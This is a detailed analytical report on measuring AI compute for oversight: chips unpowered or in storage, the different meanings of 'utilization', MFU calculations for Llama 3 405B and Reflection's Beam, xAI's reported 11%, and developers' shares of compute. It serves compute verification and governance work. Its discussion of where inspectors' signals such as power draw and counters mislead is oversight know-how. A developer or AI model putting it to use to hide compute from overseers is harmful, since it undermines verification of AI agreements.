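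Zitron's figure for the total capacity of Microsoft's 2.2 million chips, 1.993 GW, also looks too low. It works out to 906 W per chip, which looks like the rated power of the chip alone. An H100 needs about 1,454 W of IT power, and a GB200 needs more. If so, the chips would need well over 3 GW of IT power. Zitron cites a later Bloomberg report that only about 2 of Microsoft's 12 GW are centred on AI chips, but the match may be coincidental. Both figures describe capacity in operation, so finding out how many chips Microsoft has in storage would also require knowing how many it bought.

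Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in November 2025 that the company's main problem was a shortage of power rather than a glut of compute, and that it might have chips in inventory that it could not plug in. Nobody has published a reliable count of such chips.

### Chips without power and chips without customers

Chips can be idle because they have no electricity or because nobody wants to use them. A lack of electricity lowers the share of chips that are switched on, while a lack of customers usually lowers the share that are busy. An overseer should distinguish between these two kinds of idle chips because a connected cluster without customers could start training a model almost at once, whereas racks in a warehouse would first need a site with power.

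Rental prices help show whether unused chips more often lack customers or power. When chips lack customers, owners compete for users and rents fall. When chips lack power, running chips become scarce and rents rise. In October 2026, an index of rents for Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell chip, stood at $6.01 an hour, up 40% from its January low of $4.29 and close to its record. The index covers clouds other than the hyperscalers. A Goldman Sachs trader quoted by 龙 said that even the old A100 still earned good money. Fortune (2026) reported in August that CoreWeave had sold out its capacity and that its revenue had risen 112% in a year. Jassy said that Amazon's capacity was sold out for 2026 and nearly sold out for 2027.

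Cloud companies have an obvious interest in saying they are sold out, so high GPU rents are better evidence of demand. These rents weaken Zitron's comparison of GPUs with the unsold Atari cartridges buried in New Mexico, but not his $200 billion figure, because a large stock of unpowered chips would itself push rents up. High rents are compatible with almost any number of chips in warehouses, as long as customers would use those chips if they were running.

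In China in early 2025, chips seemed to sit idle more for lack of customers. Local governments and companies had rushed to build hundreds of AI data centres, many of them built by firms with little experience. In March 2025 MIT Technology Review relayed reports in the Chinese press that up to 80% of the newly built computing capacity was unused. The monthly rent for a server with eight H100s had also fallen to about 75,000 yuan, from a peak of around 180,000. The 80% is the top of a range and applies only to new facilities, so multiplying China's whole stock of chips by 20% would not give a sound estimate of how many were in use. The figure is also old for a market that changes this quickly. The falling rents do suggest that much of this capacity could have been used at short notice if someone had wanted it.

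### Signs an inspector could use

Electricity use is the most direct sign that chips are switched on, because a chip that draws no power is not computing. If a registry lists 72,000 GB300s at a site, that is 1,000 racks. At full load they would draw up to 142 MW, and the whole site would draw about 199 MW after multiplying by 1.4 for the building's overhead. If the grid meter shows 70 MW, about 50 MW is reaching the IT equipment, enough to run some 350 racks at full load. The other 650 might still be in crates, or all 1,000 might be on but lightly used.

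Changes in a site's power draw over time help a little in estimating how many chips are switched on. CoreWeave uses power draw to follow what its customers are doing. RCR Wireless' *CoreWeave frames 2025 as 'landmark year'* reports that CoreWeave's CEO, Michael Intrator, said training consumes a lot of power and consumption steps down for inference. A site running steadily near its maximum power is unlikely to have many of its listed chips switched off. If a site runs at a third of its maximum, an inspector would have to meter individual racks or walk through the building to find out how many chips are on.

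Nearly all the electricity that enters a chip leaves it as heat, so outsiders can use a site's cooling equipment to check how many chips it could be running. SemiAnalysis saw in satellite images that the New Jersey site had chillers for only 25 MW when its developer was promising 50 MW. Missing chillers are strong evidence that a hall is not running at its planned load, but installed chillers only set an upper limit on the load, since the hall may still lack chips or power.

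Grid records give the earliest date a site could have started running on grid power. A chip delivered in March to a building that the utility connected in September was off for at least six months, unless the owner had generators on site. More and more owners do, so the inspector should also look at air-quality permits and gas supply. In New Mexico, filings about a gas pipeline gave outsiders reason to doubt Oracle's opening date for a campus about a year before that date.

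An inspector has to rely on the owner's books for chips that never reached a site. Published accounts are too coarse, as Zitron's estimate shows, but the records behind them are much better. A company has to know when each asset enters service to start depreciating it, and a scheme like Early Rack Receipt produces a dated record when the company takes ownership of a rack. An inspector could use the two dates to calculate how long each rack waited, and a chip registry could require owners to report both. Amazon also keeps an internal dashboard called "Secured Power at Risk", which tracks transmission bottlenecks, demands to cut consumption, and grid allocations that it could lose by missing a deadline. An inspector with access to the dashboard would know which sites to ask about first, and could then visit them to count the crates.

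## Measuring how busy running chips are

A chip that is switched on may still be idle. The grid meter gives a rough idea of how often that happens, and the operator's own monitoring gives a better one. But operators use "utilization" for at least four different measurements, and a chip can score 95% on one and 20% on another in the same hour. Published figures for whole groups of chips run from 5% to 93%, and much of that spread comes from people measuring different things.

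### Four readings with one name

Suppose a customer rents an A100 for 57 minutes of an hour. The chip has 108 processing units and a rated power of 400 W. The customer's program runs for 54 of those minutes, but it is small and keeps only 24 of the 108 units active.

| Reading | What it measures | The invented hour | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reserved | Time in which a user holds the chip | 57 of 60 minutes | 95% |
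| Running | Time in which any program is executing on the chip | 54 of 60 minutes | 90% |
| Units active | Average share of processing units that have work | 24 of 108 units for 54 minutes | 20% |
| Power | Average power drawn, divided by rated power | 240 of 400 W | 60% |

Cloud companies care most about the reserved share because it determines what they earn. The running share is what Nvidia's standard monitoring tool displays as GPU utilization. It doesn't measure how much of the chip a program uses, and Sheinberg, Gupta and Li (2026) point out in *Plenty of Room in the Middle* that a program occupying one of an A100's 108 units can still show up as 100%. They used a different Nvidia counter that averages over all the units, which gives the third reading. Even that reading can overstate how busy the chip is, since an active unit may be waiting for data. The power reading is higher than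 the third because the chip's memory also uses electricity and its clock keeps running fast when most units are empty.

The chain from chips to a training run uses the second reading, 90%, as the busy share. MFU compares a program's arithmetic with the peak of the whole chip, so it already includes the loss from the 84 empty units. Multiplying MFU by the 20% reading instead would count that loss twice and make the answer 4.5 times too low.

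### Chips that hold a job and wait

The most detailed recent measurements come from universities. Lei, Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters*, recorded the power and activity of 756 GPUs every second for 31 days in February and March 2026. They sorted each second of each chip's time into three states:

- **Deep idle:** the chip has no program loaded.
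- **Execution-idle:** a program is loaded, but for at least five seconds the chip's compute and memory activity stays below 5% and its data traffic below 1 GB/s.
- **Active:** a program is loaded and activity is above those limits.

Execution-idle chips use a lot of electricity. One L40S, a mid-range Nvidia chip, drew about 110 W while its job waited and about 35 W after the job ended. The authors suspect that chips keep their clocks fast to respond quickly when work resumes. This is reasonable for a pause of a few milliseconds, but in a controlled test the power stayed high even after 2,048 seconds, more than half an hour. The newest chip in the study, the B200, also shows the effect. The study's energy figures imply a draw of about 220 W, roughly a fifth of the chip's rated power.

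For jobs that lasted at least two hours, time and energy divided as follows:

| State | Share of time | Share of energy |
|---|---|---|
| Deep idle | 24% | 7% |
| Execution-idle | 15% | 10% |
| Active | 61% | 83% |

Even chips that a long job had reserved were active only 61% of the time. Some of the deep idle time came at the start of jobs, such as while a job downloaded a large model. After a program had loaded, its chip spent about a fifth of the time waiting. That fraction would be 24% if the five-second rule used a one-second minimum instead, and 16% if it used ten seconds.

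The kind of work matters much more. Training jobs spent 13% of their loaded time waiting, and batch inference, which works through a fixed pile of inputs, spent 12%. Online serving, where a model answers requests as they arrive, spent 61%. A serving chip has to keep its model loaded between requests, which come in bursts.

A university's serving jobs could get unusually few requests, so Lei and colleagues also used L40S chips to replay public records of request times from commercial services. The chips were idle 14% of the time with chat requests from Alibaba's Qwen models and 76% with coding requests from Microsoft's Azure cloud. These figures include every gap between requests, however short. The replay used one small model on a fixed number of chips, so it doesn't account for operators who reassign chips when traffic falls. It is better evidence that commercial serving has idle gaps than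 of how long they last.

The outsider's estimate in the first section assumed that chips are busy 60 to 90% of the time. These results suggest that the range is reasonable for training but could be much too high for a fleet that mostly serves customers. However, only 32 of the 756 chips were H100s or B200s, so the results may not hold for fleets built from those chips.

Power is a poor substitute for these measurements. The whole cluster used 41.6% of the energy it would have used at its rated power, but this does not mean that its chips were busy 41.6% of the time. An L40S, which is rated at 350 W, could average 110 W over a day by holding a waiting program and doing no work, or by running at full power for 24% of the day and sitting in deep idle at 35 W for the rest (0.24 × 350 + 0.76 × 35 ≈ 110). In one of the paper's tests, moving the same requests from eight chips onto fewer cut energy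 use to 56% of its original level, while average activity hardly changed. Anyone who uses power readings to check a developer's claims has to allow for this.

### Half of jobs below 5%

Sheinberg and colleagues took measurements ten times a second on a Princeton University research cluster of 319 A100s. Over ten days in autumn 2024, 150 users submitted 7,399 jobs. Half the jobs kept less than 5% of the processing units active on average.

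Average activity across all the cluster's chips over time was 29%. Counting by job instead makes the cluster look 95% idle, because a job that lasts 30 seconds counts as much as one that lasts three days. About 14% of all jobs ended within a minute without using their GPU, and they took up 0.02% of the reserved time. Jobs that used several chips were 5% of the total but took a disproportionate share of the chip time.

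The cluster also did little of the work that concerns AI governance. Chemistry and chemical engineering accounted for 61% of the reserved time and computer science for 5%. Researchers typically waited almost two hours for one GPU and two days for several, even though about 70% of the cluster's processing capacity went unused. A long queue for chips therefore shows that they are all reserved, but much of their capacity may still be idle.

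### Alibaba's fleet

Alibaba has released the most useful data of any large operator. *Heterogeneity at Hyperscale* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes the jobs run over six months on 155,410 GPUs from several makers. The company's 81 departments share these chips for shopping, advertising, logistics and other services. Jobs with guaranteed access held 68% of the capacity on average. Alibaba fills much of the rest with low-priority jobs, which it charges less for and removes when a guaranteed job needs the chips. Together, the two kinds of job held 93% of the capacity.

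That 93% is the first reading, the reserved share. On the third reading, the median is 6% for online inference, which makes up more than half of the workload. Generative models used 94% of their chips' memory but only 5% of the processing units. Older kinds of model, such as those that recommend products, used 20% of the memory and 6% of the units.

A chip with 6% activity could be working at full capacity for under four minutes of every hour, which would make its busy share 6%, or working all the time on 6% of its units, which would make its busy share 100%. For generative models, the busy share is probably somewhere in between, since a model that fills a chip's memory tends to spend its time fetching data. An overseer who wants the busy share from an operator should therefore ask for both the running time and the activity of the units, averaged over chip-hours.

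The data exclude the training of Alibaba's large foundation models, which runs on separate clusters with the best hardware. About 70% of the chip time for online inference went to older kinds of model. The 93% and 6% figures are good evidence about a big internet company's everyday computing, but they provide little evidence of how heavily Alibaba uses its chips when it trains a new version of Qwen.

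Other researchers have reused the data, with results that seem to conflict. Zhang and Liao (2026), in *Ineffective Occupancy in Heterogeneous GPU Clusters*, found that 52.7% of about 40 million job records never became "ready", meaning the job got its chips but never finished starting up. Like Princeton's 5%, this figure counts records and doesn't measure the share of chip time. They also calculate that demand for chips was only 43.4% of supply, less than half of the 93% above, probably because some data is missing. Meiyi Li (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Flexibility*, tried to match the table that Zhang and Liao used with Alibaba's hourly records and found that the table covered only 58.8% of the chip time. Scaling up for the missing part gives about 74%, which is at least between the two shares that Alibaba's own engineers report.

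Meiyi Li also estimated the fleet's electricity use, which Alibaba did not publish. The estimate averages about 56 MW and varies by only 6% between the highest and lowest hours of a typical day. Customers' requests vary far more, but chips loaded with an AI model keep drawing power when few requests arrive, so the fleet would look steadily busy from outside. Part of this steadiness comes from the assumption that a chip serving online requests draws at least 43% of its rated power. Stopping every low-priority job would save only about 3.6 MW if the chips stayed on, and the idle chips would still draw another 2.4 MW.

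Less data is available for other large companies. According to *Harvest* (2026), a paper on borrowing unused GPU memory, ByteDance reported that its GPUs used 42% of their memory, and an inference cluster at an unnamed cloud provider used 43%. Memory use is a fifth reading, and it has little to do with the other four, as Alibaba's generative models show. Zhang and Liao cite a review that puts GPU utilization at 25 to 50% in production clusters at Alibaba, Microsoft, the Chinese AI company SenseTime and others, but this range is hard to interpret without knowing which reading each company used.

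### The 5% and the 79%

Two much more pessimistic figures have reached a wider audience. Cast AI (2026) announced that GPUs in the clusters it studied averaged 5% utilization. Knowles (2026), in *Cast AI report finds 5% GPU use in Kubernetes clusters*, gives the number of clusters as 23,000 and adds that organizations assign about 20 times more GPU capacity than they actively use, which is another way of stating the 5% figure. The clusters were all on Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds and used Kubernetes, a popular program that decides which software runs on which machines.

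Cast AI sells software that reduces waste in such clusters, so a low number helps its sales. The choice of clusters is a more serious problem. Cast AI measured clusters at organizations that later turned on its automation, before they did so, and these companies probably waste more than those that have already solved the problem themselves. The average may also give a cluster with two GPUs as much weight as one with two thousand. Finally, 5% would be close to Alibaba's 6% if it is a share of active processing units, but surprisingly low if it is a share of time.

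The other figure comes from surveys by the technology news site VentureBeat. In the September survey, 81% of enterprises running AI in production said their GPUs were idle at least half the time (*VB Pulse AI Infrastructure and Compute Report*, 2026). For July to September together, the figure was 79%, according to *意外！79%企业GPU利用率竟不足一半* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. The three surveys had 385 respondents, who worked at organizations with at least 100 employees or advised them as consultants.

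Respondents gave their own impressions, and each answer counts once however many GPUs the company has. The 79% is therefore a share of respondents, not of GPUs, and most of the GPUs in the sample could still be busy if the few companies with large fleets run them well. The monthly results stayed between 77% and 81%, which suggests that the answers are consistent but doesn't show that they are accurate.

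Neither source describes frontier developers, though some writers apply the figures to them. TechRadar's opinion piece *Why 95% of enterprise GPUs sit idle* starts from OpenAI's finances and uses the Cast AI number to argue that leading AI companies hoard chips they don't use. An employee of io.net, which sells access to other people's spare GPUs, wrote the piece. Cast AI's sample can't support the argument, because a bank or retailer that bought GPUs for projects it never finished has little in common with a company that rents almost two gigawatts of capacity to train and serve a handful of models.

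The two situations may be linked. 机器之心 suggests that many companies bought GPUs in a panic during the shortage, then found that their staff preferred the best models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Those models don't run on customers' own chips, so the companies' GPUs stay idle while their requests add to the load on chips elsewhere. If that is right, a high idle rate among ordinary companies doesn't imply a high one at the developers, and could be a sign that the developers' chips are busy.

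### Idle on purpose

Some owners deliberately leave chips idle. When Li and colleagues asked Alibaba's users about unused GPUs, the users mostly cited caution. Departments reserve enough chips to cover the busiest hour of the day and special events, and to take over when other machines fail. A shopping site that kept only enough chips for its average load would fail every evening, so it keeps a larger reserve even though much of it is idle at three in the morning.

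Researchers have their own reasons for holding GPUs they aren't using. At Alibaba, developers keep interactive sessions open for long periods to write and test code, and these sessions have the lowest activity of any kind of job. At Princeton, jobs that ran for more than eight hours without ever using their GPU took up 2.15% of all reserved time. Holding on to GPUs between experiments is understandable when the queue for several of them is two days long.

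Large clusters also lose time to repairs, because a fault in one chip can stop a job that uses thousands. Cawley (2026), in *Data centers use as little as 60% of power consumed*, reports Nvidia's claim that failures and restarts take 10% of the power that data centres use. An owner can shorten these stops by keeping spare chips ready, but the spares are idle when nothing is broken.

For an overseer, how quickly idle chips could take on other work matters as much as how many there are. At Alibaba, idle chips can take on other work within seconds. The company pays departments to mark reserved chips as "standby" when they don't need them, which frees up to 10,000 GPU-hours around midnight. Low-priority jobs use about 90% of the standby time. When a department wants its chips back, the low-priority job has up to a minute to save its work and stop, and takes 13 seconds on average. A training job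 that saves its progress regularly can stop like this and continue later on other chips, so even capacity that is free only at night could contribute to a training run.

The size of the run is a tighter limit. Alibaba's idle chips are scattered over thousands of machines, and some can't take a new job because other programs are using all the ordinary processors beside them. Li and colleagues tested how many jobs of 128 identical GPUs the fleet could accept. On Nvidia's H20, a chip made for the Chinese market, it could accept 32 if the GPUs could be anywhere and 17 if each job's GPUs had to share a network switch, which makes communication faster. On A100s it could accept eight if the GPUs could be anywhere and none if they had to share a switch. The largest free pool, about 11,000 non-Nvidia chips of a type users tended to avoid, had room for 87 such jobs. The combined peak performance of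 those chips at 16-bit precision is only about that of 2,300 H100s, compared with the 100,000 in Meta's cluster of late 2024.

Chips in a cluster built for frontier training don't have this problem. They are identical, they already share a fast network, and their owner has the software to run them as one machine. If such a cluster is idle for a month between training runs, the owner could use that month for another run.

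## Measuring how much useful arithmetic training gets from its chips

A chip that is busy all month still performs far less arithmetic than its peak rate would allow. Model FLOP utilization (MFU) is the fraction of that peak that goes into arithmetic the model needs. Meta's Llama 3 405B trained at around 40% MFU in 2024. Beam, which the American company Reflection trained in 2026, reached 21% at best. The difference comes partly from the chips and software and partly from what each developer counts.

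### Where a busy chip loses time

Much of the loss happens inside the chip. An H100 can perform about 300 operations on 16-bit numbers in the time it takes to read one byte from its memory. When it multiplies two large tables of numbers, it uses each number many times, so its arithmetic units stay busy. The smaller steps between these multiplications, such as adding or rescaling lists of numbers, use each number only once or twice, so the units mostly wait for data.

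The peak rate also assumes the chip's highest clock speed, but chips slow down when they get hot or draw too much power, and some can't reach their peak at all. *LLMQ* (2025), a paper on training with cheaper GPUs, reports that Nvidia's L40S reached about 270 trillion FLOP/s on one very large multiplication, three quarters of its official peak of 362 trillion. The 5060 Ti reached 108% of its official peak.

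A large model has to run on many chips at once, and the chips must wait for one another. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts communication overhead at roughly 10 to 15% with 64 GPUs, and says that a job on a 512-GPU cluster can run two to three times slower if its machines are scattered at random across the network. Software can also cause delays. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, Reflection found that one routine took up so many of each chip's processing units that the programs exchanging data with other chips had to wait. Replacing the routine shortened each training step by 10%.

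Meta divided the layers of Llama 3 405B among 16 groups of chips, which passed the text along like an assembly line. The last group has nothing to do until the first piece of text arrives, and the first group runs out of work before the last piece is finished. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's account of the training, gives the resulting idle time as a fraction of working time:

**idle time ÷ working time = (groups − 1) ÷ (blocks of layers per group × pieces of text per step)**

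The model's layout implies eight blocks per group. On 8,192 chips, each assembly line received 32 sequences of text per step, so if each sequence was one piece, the ratio was 15 ÷ (8 × 32), or 6%. Meta then doubled the number of chips but kept the total text per step the same, so each line received 16 sequences and the ratio rose to 12%. That increase alone would reduce an MFU of 43% to just under 41%. Meta reported a fall from 43% to 41%, which it attributed to the smaller batches.

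The slowest chip limits the speed of the rest, because they need its results to continue. A chip that works but runs slowly can therefore delay thousands of others. *TrainMover* (2024) cites measurements in which competing programs and network problems slowed the training of language models by 35% on average. A chip waiting for others is usually still running a communication program, so an operator's dashboard shows it as busy.

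### Failures, restarts and saved work

Some faults stop the job altogether. Over 54 days of Llama 3's training, Meta's job stopped 466 times, or about once every 2.8 hours. Meta had planned 47 of these stops, and confirmed or suspected hardware problems caused about 78% of the other 419. Meta still spent more than 90% of the elapsed time on useful training, mainly because software handled nearly all of the restarts and only three interruptions required significant manual work.

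Larger jobs fail more often, but an analyst can't scale the failure rate in proportion to the number of chips. *TrainMover* also cites a Meta figure of 7.9 hours between failures for a job on 1,024 GPUs. At the same rate per chip, a job on 16,384 GPUs would have failed every half hour.

Developers limit the work lost to failures by regularly saving a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, from which training can resume. If a job fails every three hours and saves once an hour, it loses half an hour of work per failure on average, or about 17% of its time. Saving every ten minutes would cut that loss to about 3%, but the chips may have to pause for each save.

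These losses can still be large in 2026, as Reflection's account of Beam shows. The main training run lasted 21.9 days on 6,144 GB300s, but only 77% of that time went into steps that contributed to the final model. Reflection used the cluster for other purposes for 1.7 of the five lost days. The run also restarted 103 times with a median delay of 9.7 minutes, or about 0.7 days in total if every restart took the median time. The remaining 2.6 days presumably went mostly to longer outages and redoing work done since the last checkpoint. Near the end of the run, Reflection introduced several fixes, including better fault detection and a different checkpoint schedule, and the useful share of time rose from 73% to 92%.

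After a restart, training also took a median of 34 minutes to return to 90% of normal MFU, and in 19 cases the job crashed again before fully recovering. Beam's average MFU of 18% includes this slow recovery, but not the stoppages or the repeated work. Chips draw power and execute operations even when they repeat lost work, so power meters and hardware counters cannot distinguish repeated work from progress.

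### A full calculation for Llama 3 405B

Llama 3 405B is an old model, but Meta published every number needed to calculate its average MFU. It has 405 billion parameters, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* confirms that Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens. Meta's model card, reproduced in Mozilla's *Meta Llama 3.1 405B*, lists 30.84 million H100 GPU-hours for the model. The card's larger figure of 39.3 million also covers two smaller models.

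| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic the model needed | 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion | 3.79 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Chip time | 30.84 million hours × 3,600 | 1.11 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds |
| Arithmetic possible at peak | 1.11 × 10¹¹ × 989 trillion FLOP/s | 1.10 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Average MFU | 3.79 × 10²⁵ ÷ 1.10 × 10²⁶ | 34.5% |

Meta reported 43% on 8,192 chips, 41% on 16,384, and 38% on 16,384 with very long texts. Two corrections explain most of the difference between these figures and 34.5%.

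The first is attention, which the rule of 6 FLOP per parameter per token leaves out. Using Erben and colleagues' detailed count of 4.06 × 10²⁵ FLOP raises the average to 37.0%. NVIDIA's count for its own Llama 405B benchmark is about 9% above the simple rule, which would give 37.6%. Meta doesn't spell out its formula, but it probably includes attention. In the stage with long texts, attention could add two thirds or more to the arithmetic, so if Meta's count left it out, the chips would have been running implausibly close to their peak.

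The second correction is for stoppages. The reported figures cover only the time when training is running, whereas the GPU-hours probably include time lost to failures. If the run had an MFU of 41% for 90% of the time, its average would be 36.9%, almost exactly the corrected figure. The close match may be partly coincidental, because Meta says only that the useful share of the time was above 90% and doesn't specify in the model card whether the GPU-hours include later fine-tuning or abandoned attempts.

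Applying the reported 41% utilization to all 30.84 million GPU-hours gives 4.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 19% more than Meta's own figure of 3.8 × 10²⁵. A difference that large could determine whether a run close to a legal threshold is counted as above or below it.

### Figures from 2025 and 2026

The same calculation for Beam gives a much lower result. Each token uses 23.4 billion of the model's parameters, and Reflection trained it on 23.8 trillion tokens, which takes 3.34 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The 6,144 chips could have performed 2.62 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 21.9 days, so average utilization over all chip-hours was 12.8%. Reflection's own figures imply slightly more (18% × 77% = 13.9%). Rounding, and averaging over steps instead of time, may explain part of the difference.

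Beam's training therefore got about 287 trillion useful FLOP/s from each GB300, while Llama 3's got 341 trillion from each H100. A GB300 is usually counted as about 2.5 H100s, so an analyst who converted Reflection's chips to H100-equivalents and applied Llama 3's average would overestimate Beam's training compute by a factor of three. Counting racks would make the error worse, because Reflection used only 64 of the 72 chips in each rack for the main job and kept the others as spares for less urgent work. The main job's 6,144 chips would have occupied 96 racks, which hold 6,912 chips.

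Smaller runs can get more useful arithmetic from each chip because they need less communication between chips. *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) reports that a model with 8 billion parameters processed 450,017 tokens per second on 60 GH200s, each of which contains an H100-class GPU. That works out to about 36% of the 16-bit peak. The model fitted on a single chip, so the researchers didn't have to split it across several.

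Averages over many jobs are usually lower than figures for one well-tuned run. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (Pedersen, Ahn et al., 2026) describes a review of large clusters inside Nvidia. Training MFU averaged about 20% over two weeks, although Nvidia's engineers consider 35 to 50% healthy. That average covers only the roughly one-fifth of workloads that reported their MFU. Fleets also train models other than language models. *EvoSkillRec* (2026) measured an MFU of 1.43% for a video recommendation model and describes low values as common for such models.

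| Training work | Chips | Number format | MFU | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 405B (2024, for comparison) | 16,384 H100s | 16-bit | 41% while running; 34.5% over all chip-hours | *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* and calculation above |
| 8-billion-parameter language model (2025) | 60 GH200s | Not stated | About 36%, derived | *Positional Fragility in LLMs* |
| Beam, main training (2026) | 6,144 GB300s | Mostly 16-bit | 21% at steady speed; 12.8% over all chip-hours | *Beam Model Technical Report* and calculation above |
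| Beam, later training with 32,000-token context | Not stated | Mostly 16-bit | 13.7% | *Beam Model Technical Report* |
| Beam, later training with 512,000-token context | Not stated | Mostly 16-bit | 7.7% | *Beam Model Technical Report* |
| Nvidia's internal clusters (2026) | Not stated | Not stated | About 20% | Pedersen and colleagues |
| Video recommendation model (2026) | 6 A800s | 16-bit | 1.43% | *EvoSkillRec* |

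Beam's is the only large, recent language model run in the table, so its MFU may not be typical. But it is below the 20 to 60% range assumed in the outsider's estimate in the first section. Starting that range at 10% would be safer for a recent model, and would double the ratio between the estimate's high and low ends. An overseer also cannot yet work out independently what MFU a run should have had. Baker and colleagues list estimating the best achievable MFU for a given workload and cluster as an open research problem for verifying AI agreements.

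### xAI's 11%

In spring 2026 The Information reported that Elon Musk's AI company xAI had around 500,000 Nvidia GPUs and an MFU of about 11% "in recent weeks". The MFU figure came from a person who had seen it in an internal memo. A researcher at a rival company called 11% appallingly low, but added that most of xAI's competitors found it hard to pass 40%.

Business Insider's *XAI reorganizes its engineering team ahead of SpaceX IPO* had described the memo earlier but didn't mention the 11% figure. The memo came from Michael Nicolls, an executive at SpaceX, which had bought xAI in February. He called the training performance of xAI's compute "embarrassingly low" and said the company planned to improve it significantly within two months.

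Neither report makes clear what the 11% is an average of. It could describe one training run, or all the chips xAI owns, including those that were idle or serving users. The Information attributes the low figure partly to researchers using many GPUs in a burst and then stopping to study the results. Such pauses would lower the average for a fleet but not the MFU of a run in progress, so this explanation fits a fleet average better. If the 11% is a fleet average, xAI's training software could be quite ordinary, because runs with an MFU of 35% that occupied 31% of the fleet's chip time would produce the same figure.

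The two readings imply very different amounts of compute. If all 500,000 chips had the peak rate of an H100 and averaged 11% of it, every eight days they did as much useful arithmetic as the whole Llama 3 405B run. If the 11% describes a run on 100,000 of them, that run would have needed 40 days to do as much, and nothing is known about the other 400,000. A fleet average already accounts for idle time and other uses, so an analyst who uses one in place of a run's MFU should not deduct them again.

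It is also unclear which number format the 11% assumes. If xAI divided by the chips' 8-bit peak, the same work would be about 22% of their 16-bit peak. The 11% may also include unnecessary work. *xAI GPU Cluster Utilization Remains Low at 11%* (2026), a short online summary of The Information's article, mentions that some teams reportedly reran finished tests to make their usage look better. The claim is second-hand, but MFU can rise this way without any progress in training.

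Mujtaba, in *xAI Is Reportedly Using Just 11% of Its 550,000 NVIDIA GPUs*, misread xAI's 11% as meaning that only about 60,000 GPUs were in use, although all 550,000 could have been running at 11% of their peak. He also compared the 11% with 43% for Meta, which matches Llama 3's figure on 8,192 chips in 2024, so he may have compared a single run with a whole fleet. If xAI's figure is a fleet average, Nvidia's 20% would be a fairer comparison, and 11% looks poor but less extraordinary beside it.

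xAI's owner now has a stronger reason to avoid waste, since it rents chips to Anthropic and Google. By November Musk had warned engineers that "wasting GPUs" was a firing offence, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google*.

### Why figures from different years don't compare

Llama 3 is a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token, while Beam is a mixture of experts that uses under 5% of its parameters for each token. The chips training Beam have to send each token to the other chips that hold the sub-networks it needs, and each sub-network then works on fewer tokens at a time, so the chips move more data for each useful operation. A lower MFU is therefore normal for a mixture-of-experts model and doesn't by itself mean its developer is less competent.

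Sparse models also make it easier to get the numerator wrong, and the wrong result can still look plausible. Pedersen and colleagues describe a sparse model training on 288 GPUs with a reported MFU of 54%, apparently one of the best jobs at Nvidia. Hardware counters showed 26%. The training software had calculated MFU with a formula that didn't fit the model's design.

Their alternative uses measurements from the chip rather than details of the model. It multiplies the fraction of clock cycles in which the chip's matrix multiplication units are active by the clock speed as a fraction of its maximum. In controlled tests, the result came within two percentage points of MFU after a correction for the padding that chips add to awkwardly sized matrices. Across 608 real training jobs, its correlation with reported MFU was 0.78. The method's advantage for an overseer is that it doesn't depend on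 the developer's formula. But it counts every operation the units execute, including recalculated and repeated ones, so the result is closer to hardware FLOP utilization (HFU) than to MFU.

Long texts also affect the numerator, because they increase attention's share of the arithmetic and Reflection doesn't count attention. That share was only about 2% in Beam's main training but probably much larger in the stage with a 512,000-token context, so some of the fall to 7.7% may come from leaving attention out. For small models, counting attention makes a difference even at ordinary text lengths. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) includes it and counts 57.9 billion FLOP per token for a model with 8 billion parameters, 20% more than the simple rule gives. If the 8-billion-parameter model in the table has the same design, this formula would raise its MFU from 36% to about 44%.

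MFU depends on which number format's peak rate is used as the denominator. An H100 that performs 600 trillion useful FLOP/s while training a model with 8-bit numbers has an MFU of 61% against the 16-bit peak and 30% against the 8-bit peak. The gap is larger with 4-bit numbers, and *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* notes that the MFU of a 4-bit run can exceed 100% when measured against the 16-bit peak. Real runs mix formats. The paper's 4-bit experiments keep the model's last layer in 16 bits, for example, so no single peak on the datasheet describes them. An analyst given only a percentage should ask for the peak rate in FLOP/s that the developer divided by.

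Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from how well it did, causes the largest problem. Most of the chips used for it generate attempts, which is inference. Generating a token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter, and training on it takes another 6. Applying the usual rule only to the tokens used for training therefore misses at least a quarter of the arithmetic, and more if the developer discards some attempts. Generation also depends heavily on memory speed, so it tends to use less of a chip's peak arithmetic speed. If a fifth of the chips train at an MFU of 20% and the rest generate attempts at 5%, a run that is working normally averages 8%.

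Beam's reinforcement learning ran on about 10,500 GB300s for roughly four weeks, or around 7 million chip-hours, more than twice as many as the main training run. Reflection published no MFU for this stage. Between 80 and 84% of the chips generated attempts. The others used full recomputation, so their HFU would be about a third higher than their MFU.

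## Tracing compute to its users and to single training runs

The largest uncertainty in the first section's outside estimate was the share of a fleet's work that goes into one training run. To narrow it, an analyst has to know which developers use the world's chips and what each uses them for. The evidence on who uses the chips is now fairly good, but there is less evidence on what they use them for, and most of it comes from financial documents, which give figures in dollars rather than FLOP.

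### Which developers use the chips

In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20 to 30% of the AI compute in operation at the end of 2025. These three and the frontier AI divisions of Google and Meta (Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs) were the five best-supplied developers, and together they probably had less than half. In September Epoch AI published a separate estimate for each of the five. The table shows each estimate as a share of the running compute given earlier, which was 16 million H100-equivalents with a one-quarter start-up delay and 12 million with a two-quarter delay.

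| Developer | H100-equivalents, December 2025 | 90% interval | Share of 16 million | Share of 12 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% | 13% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% | 10% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% | 8% |
| xAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% | 5% |
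| All five | 6.13 million | | 38% | 51% |

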